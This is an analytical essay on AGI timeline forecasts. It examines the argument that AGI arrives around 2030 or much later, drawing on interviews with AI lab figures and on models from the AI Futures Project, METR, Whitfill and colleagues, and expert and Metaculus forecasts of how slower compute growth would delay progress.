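The people who build AI models rarely make the whole argument. Patel interviewed five of them between May 2025 and February 2026, and only Sholto Douglas endorsed both halves.

| Speaker | Interview | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | May 2025 | Both halves |
| Trenton Bricken, Anthropic | May 2025 | Only an early date, for white-collar automation |
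| Andrej Karpathy, formerly OpenAI | October 2025 | A date of about 2035 |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Only a limit to scaling |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | An early date and a limit to compute growth, but no fall in the yearly chance |

### Douglas and Bricken

When Patel described Erdil and Besiroglu's reasoning, Douglas replied that the result was "like a bimodal distribution" (one with two peaks). He said the "this decade or bust" section of *Situational Awareness* came from a conversation he'd had with Aschenbrenner. He explained that companies could raise training compute dramatically for the next couple of years, especially for reinforcement learning.

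A slowdown in compute sometimes produces two peaks in the yearly chance of AGI. Suppose the requirement for AGI follows a bell curve centred 10 OOMs above the mid-2025 level, with a standard deviation of 4 OOMs. On the growth rates used above, the yearly probability, as seen from 2025, rises to 6.4% at the end of 2030, drops to 2.1%, then rises to 3.5% in 2042. In this example, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 15%. With a bell curve, a second peak appears only if that chance is below 50%, so someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive by then should expect one peak followed by a low tail.

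Douglas was much more confident. He thought AI that could step into a white-collar job was very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five, or by May 2030. Bricken agreed that white-collar work would be automated within five years, even if AI progress stalled completely. He said the work is so valuable that companies could afford to collect data on every task and teach the tasks to the models one by one.

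This belief weakens the second half of the argument, that AGI will come much later if it doesn't come by about 2030. If existing algorithms and more data are enough to automate office work, the end of compute growth wouldn't delay that automation for long. Patel disagreed in his June essay, estimating that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. He argued that collecting more data doesn't help a model learn one employer's preferences.

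As a test, Patel also asked whether a lack of even reasonably robust computer-use agents by May 2026 would mean that they were in the "bust timeline". Douglas said he would be extremely surprised and would expect AGI later, but wouldn't necessarily conclude that they were in a bust. In February 2026 Amodei reported that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, but he still named unreliable computer use as one obstacle to deployment. That progress is faster than a bust would suggest, but falls short of the dependable agents Douglas had predicted.

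### Amodei's two limits

Amodei, who worked on OpenAI's 2018 study of compute growth, is now Anthropic's chief executive. He gives his odds in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He uses the phrase in the title to mean that AI has climbed from the level of a school student to that of a professional and is close to matching the best human experts, not that growth will soon stop. He calls the end point a "country of geniuses in a data center".

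He gives a 90% chance of getting there within ten years and, as a hunch, about even odds of getting there in one to three. These numbers imply little or no fall in the yearly chance. If the even odds cover three years, the yearly chance averages 21% both in those years and in the next seven. If they cover two years, it falls from an average of 29% in those years to 18% in the next eight. When discussing whether AI could learn a video editor's job, he put the ten-year figure at 95% or more. With that figure, and even odds over three years, the yearly chance would rise.

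Amodei's two remaining doubts also differ from Patel's because they don't depend on companies running out of money for larger models. He gives about a 5% chance to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. He gives another 5% to the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

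Yet Amodei does expect compute growth to end. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this was tripling each year, which could bring it to 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. After two more years of tripling, it would cost $27 trillion to $40 trillion, about the size of the US economy. "At some point you run out of money in the economy," Amodei said. He thinks AI might make the economy grow by 10% to 20% a year, which is far too little to pay for compute that triples each year.

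Amodei therefore accepts the premise about compute but doesn't reach Patel's conclusion. He describes spending on training levelling off after the country of geniuses exists. He doesn't discuss the case where spending levels off first, which the second half of the argument covers.

Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more compute if such AI was so close. Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and that it would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of compute a year and earned only $800 billion. So even someone who expects AGI within three years can have good reason to limit spending until then, which makes it more likely that compute growth slows before AGI arrives. Amodei is still confident that the industry will earn trillions of dollars before 2030.

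### Sutskever and Karpathy on missing ideas

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said AI was now returning to research, "just with big computers". Text for the initial stage of training is finite, and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. At fourfold growth a year, such an increase takes a little over three years, so his doubt applied to most of the remaining scale-up.

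He objects that models generalise much worse than people, who learn from fewer examples and apply what they learn more reliably. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

Sutskever also thinks finding the missing piece may not require the largest computers. Researchers built AlexNet with two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he said would equal about two of today's chips. If he's right, a slowdown in compute growth after 2030 would only slightly reduce the chance of the next breakthrough. Erdil, by contrast, thinks algorithmic progress depends on more compute.

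The history gives both of them some support. Patel pointed out that the transformer became important only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A researcher may need few chips to find an idea but many more to confirm that it is the right one. Even if the number of chips grows slowly after 2030, companies will have far more than they had in 2025, so a shortage of compute for testing ideas need not be severe.

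Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave Patel a date well after the scale-up in compute. Patel titled the October 2025 interview *AGI is still a decade away* and quoted Karpathy beneath the title as saying that the problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult". Karpathy bases his date on the difficulty of the research, not on the supply of compute. A date of about 2035 fits badly with a yearly chance that peaks before 2030, unless he also thinks AGI has a good chance of arriving earlier.

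### How the slogan spread

By May 2025 Patel was using "2030, or bust" as shorthand in conversation. The newsletter TheSequence put a version of it in a headline on 7 August, two months after his essay. It opens by saying that AGI might arrive by 2030 if compute keeps growing at its present rate, an idea it credits to unnamed "many experts". It then predicts diminishing returns in the 2030s because of limits on energy, money and hardware.

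The newsletter's opening is milder than its headline. There, the newsletter concludes that researchers will need new algorithms and designs after 2030, but doesn't estimate how much the chance of AGI would fall. The headline shows that the phrase had spread beyond the people who first used it, but not where the newsletter found it.

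## Forecasting models in which slower compute growth delays AGI

Patel and the lab researchers mostly discussed the yearly chance of AGI without calculating it. Other forecasters have built models that take compute growth as an input, so readers can check whether the modeled chance is high until about 2030 and low afterwards. In the models published in enough detail, the chance falls but stays well above zero. The delays from slower compute growth are mostly a few years long.

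### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The group's members include Kokotajlo, who had told Patel there was an even chance of continual learning by the end of 2028. The model forecasts a series of milestones instead of AGI itself. An early one is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. A later one, closer to AGI, is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

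The model starts from METR's time horizons. A forecaster guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts that into an amount of effective compute and simulates how soon a leading company would reach it. The simulation allows for slower growth in compute, staff and data, which would delay the milestone, and for AI speeding up AI research, which would bring it forward. It also allows for each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, since an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

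Slower growth in compute and staff has a modest effect on the forecast date. With median settings, the project's older model put a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027, and the new model puts it in December 2031. Lower forecasts of compute and staff growth account for about one of those five years. Another two come from a lower estimate of how much early AI systems speed up research, one from counting the compute that experiments need, and one from other revised estimates. The one-year figure reflects the difference between two forecasts of compute and staff growth, so it doesn't measure the full effect of the slowdown.

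Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The chance that one arrives in a given year, if none has yet, therefore averages about 11% in the five years before mid-2032 and 3% in the five decades after. This drop resembles the one in the 2030-or-later argument but comes a little later than 2030.

But Lifland's long tail also has other causes. With his settings, the model alone gives a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He chose a later median mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and might underestimate data shortages. As in Cotra's forecast, the yearly chance of AGI would probably fall somewhat even if compute growth didn't slow, once the scenarios in which AGI is easier to build had been ruled out.

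In a reply to a reader, an author at the AI Futures Project named slower growth in inputs as one cause of the tail. The author wrote that if the milestone starts to look further away, the uncertainty spreads over more years, partly because of the shape of the distribution and partly because compute and staff grow more slowly in later years.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He also thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, well before 2030. Like Todd, he reasoned that the compute used for reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing faster than total compute.

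### How sharply the inputs slow

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives approximate figures for the slowdown. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, reduced the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model to 8 and chose a compute projection that roughly matches the project's after 2030.

| Input | Growth until 2029 | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.6x a year | 2x a year in 2030, falling steadily to 1.25x in 2058 |
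| Human researchers | 2x a year | 1.1x a year |

Compute growth slows less abruptly than hiring. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute growth falls by about a quarter in 2030, and compute still grows almost 1.9x a year in 2035. On 80,000 Hours' figures, the fall is about two-thirds.

Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032, two or three years into this slowdown. The slowdown doesn't prevent this because automation makes human researchers more productive. When AI has automated a share *f* of research tasks, *L* researchers working only on the remaining tasks make progress on them as fast as *L* / (1 − *f*) people would without AI. Going from 50% to 90% automation therefore makes them five times as productive, the same gain as increasing their number by 10% a year for 17 years.

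The share itself depends on effective compute *K*:

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*K* / *E*)^*v*

Here *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly more compute leads to more automation. Over Kwa's range for *v*, going from 50% to 99% of tasks takes between 3.0 and 8.4 OOMs of effective compute. In January 2026, Kwa's central assumptions were that compute grew 2.6x a year and algorithms became 5x more efficient each year, which together increase effective compute by 13x, or 1.1 OOMs, a year. At that constant rate, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Over most of that range, AI would reach 99% before the slowdown had lasted long.

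Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress hits a wall. He says progress hits a wall if roughly all three of these happen: compute and staff growth slow in about 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new ways to turn spending into better performance. The argument that AGI comes by about 2030 or much later usually has good support for the slowdown in compute and staff growth, but weaker support for the other two conditions.

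Kwa spent about 15 hours on the forecast, and most of the parameters are educated guesses, so its single date is less certain than it looks. He couldn't usefully test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Some assumptions push the date later, such as the assumption that AI never automates every task. Another pushes it earlier, because compute can substitute for research labour more easily than in the AI Futures Project's model.

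Kwa built the simpler model partly because one setting in the original has a large effect. Changing how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year shift is far larger than the one-year shift the project attributed to its lower forecasts of compute and staff.

### The August 2026 update

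In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasting model less dependent on time horizons. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model can now also estimate the compute needed for an Automated Coder from AI companies' revenue or from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. The forecasters give uplift the most weight because they find it easier to estimate an Automated Coder's uplift than its time horizon.

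A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding 2x faster, that the amount above 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20x faster. The amount above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. This calculation puts the Automated Coder before any slowdown in 2030, so the slowdown can affect only later progress.

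However, the estimate of present uplift is uncertain. The Anthropic staff survey that 80,000 Hours also cites gave 4x. A METR study had found only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

With the settings of Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thinks this is too confident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%.

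| Halstead's forecast | Average yearly chance, August 2026 to January 2030 | Average yearly chance, January 2030 to January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30% | About 20% |
| After his adjustments | 24% | 13% |

The yearly chance falls after 2030, as the argument implies. But in both rows, if the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2030, it still has at least an even chance of arriving in the following five years. Halstead therefore gives considerable probability to arrival in the early 2030s, as in the middle one of Todd's three futures. The Automated Coder is a narrower milestone than AGI, so AGI could come later.

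The update reports that the group's dates had become slightly earlier. All its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. The forecasters had not revised the inputs for compute and labour since December, although Halstead had come to expect more spending on data centres. New inputs could make the scale-up larger or longer.

### Compute in *AI 2040*

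The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040*, a scenario that ends with superintelligence in 2040, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. The ten-year delay is therefore a policy choice and provides no evidence that shortages of chips or money would cause a similar delay.

In the scenario, the governments try to restrict algorithms more than chips, and companies keep building data centres. One commenter preferred to limit compute heavily and let algorithms keep improving, though more slowly, and thought the compute limits alone would delay AGI by 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. That is much longer than the delays in the models, probably because a strict legal limit could cut compute growth more than a shortage would. Another commenter expected researchers to find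 an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, in which case neither limits on data centres nor shortages would delay AGI for long.

The AI Futures Project has published higher compute forecasts before. In April 2025 it estimated that AI computing worldwide would reach 435 GW by 2030, according to *Compute Forecast* by Europe 2031, another scenario project. Europe 2031 assumes somewhat slower growth, in line with what it describes as forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project.

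### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues give the most direct estimate of the delay for tasks of different lengths. They assume that time horizons depend on effective training compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Slower compute growth therefore reduces progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

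They also project compute from the spending forecasts OpenAI made in 2025. In this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assume that growth after 2030 continues at the rate forecast for 2029 to 2030, and that the compute a dollar buys increases at its past rate throughout.

| Task length and success rate | Delay compared with the earlier trend |
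|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 2 years |
| One week, 50%, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |
| One month, 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month, 80% | 7 years |

The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher reliability requirements because models reach these harder targets later in the period of slow compute growth. The delay also grows if each tenfold increase in compute lengthens time horizons by less than the one before, because even a one-week task then requires more compute.

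To test whether the returns diminish, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods were nearly the same within each family, so compute explained most of the differences. Each tenfold increase in compute made time horizons about 2.8 times longer, and this relationship was nearly steady over four orders of magnitude, flattening slightly at the top. The researchers don't consider two families decisive, but if the flattening is real, they regard the delays projected without diminishing returns as a lower limit.

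In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute, so a million automated researchers would not speed it up. This assumption matters more once AI can do research. An appendix includes human staff, and halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix still leaves out automated researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster than a company can hire people. Kwa includes them, which helps explain why he expects 99% automation in 2032 even though compute growth slows. The delays in the table are more plausible if experiments are the main bottleneck, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

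The table also depends on a starting point from 2025, when time horizons had been doubling every seven months. If they were at 16 hours in May 2026 and kept doubling every four months, they would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in mid-2027, before a slowdown that began in 2028 could delay them.

### A slowdown in 2030, step by step

From the same starting point, the delay depends on the target. Suppose time horizons at 50% reliability are 16 hours in May 2026 and double every four months until January 2030, then every eight months. One work-year is 2,000 hours.

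Time horizons have to grow by a factor of 125 to reach one work-year. That takes about seven doublings, or 28 months, so they reach it around the end of August 2028. The slowdown doesn't affect this date because it starts sixteen months later.

A target of 1,000 work-years, equivalent to 200 people working for five years, would take about 17 doublings to reach from May 2026. The first 11 would happen before January 2030 and bring time horizons to about 33,000 hours, or 16 work-years. The remaining six would take about two years at the old pace and four at the slower pace, so the slowdown moves the date from about the start of 2032 to about the start of 2034.

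A slowdown therefore delays only the targets that AI hasn't yet reached, and here the delay is years rather than decades. But halving the pace is a mild assumption. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, it corresponds to compute growth falling from 4x a year to 2x. The next table applies the rule to lower growth rates.

| Compute growth from January 2030 | Time for each doubling | Date for 1,000 work-years | Delay |
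|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 4 months | Start of 2032 | None |
| 2x a year | 8 months | Start of 2034 | 2 years |
| 1.56x a year | 12.5 months | Early 2036 | 4 years |
| 1.4x a year | 16.5 months | Early 2038 | 6 years |
| 1.3x a year | 21 months | Mid-2040 | 8 years |

80,000 Hours, Nesov and Epoch AI derive the last three rates from limits on chips or budgets. Each of these rates delays a time horizon of 1,000 work-years by less than a decade, even though the rule already assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with compute. A delay of several decades would require a much more distant target, strongly diminishing returns, or a missing ability that longer time horizons don't capture. Growth might also slow gradually instead of in a single month. Epoch AI's work on lead times suggests that each expansion will take companies longer than the last, which would start the slowdown earlier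 but make it less abrupt.

These dates are illustrations, because nobody can yet measure time horizons of this length. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The example starts at that limit. It also depends on a test being able to establish a horizon of 1,000 work-years, and METR would first need tasks of that size and people to attempt them.

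No one knows which horizon would amount to AGI, either. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would need a 100-year horizon. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take a little over three years if the horizon doubled every four months and nearly seven if it doubled every eight.

### Expert panels and forecasting websites

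Surveys ask people for dates without fixing compute growth in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecast date is when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after the system first appears.

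The median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives the overall chance by each year, but only approximately, because the medians of separate answers may not be exactly consistent with each other.

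| Period | Chance by the end of the period | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 to 2039 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2066 to 2099 | 80% | 2.0% |

The published figures show the yearly chance rising in the 2040s, with no drop after 2030. They don't rule out a drop in 2030, because the first period includes years before and after it. For example, a chance of 2.7% a year until the end of 2030 and 1.1% a year from then until 2039 would also add up to 20%. The figures do conflict with a high chance of AGI before 2030, at least under this demanding definition.

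The panel's short-term forecasts were cautious. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, double the best result when the survey opened. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but if the horizon doubled every four months from Mythos Preview's result, it would reach eight hours in less than six months. The panel could be too cautious about coding tasks and still be right about AGI, which requires success across every mainly non-physical occupation.

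Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gives earlier dates for different definitions. In July 2026 its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A system can meet the weaker definition by passing a fixed set of tests, including a conversation, school mathematics and a video game. The stronger definition has harder tests and also requires the system to physically assemble a model car, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, based on an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market.

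Such differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. The project also cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast from AI academics was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for fully automating every occupation.

The Metaculus dates also don't show whether the yearly chance of AGI drops after 2030. A constant chance of about 10.5% a year from July 2026 would produce a median of October 2032, but so would a chance of 13% a year until the end of 2030 and 4.5% a year after that.
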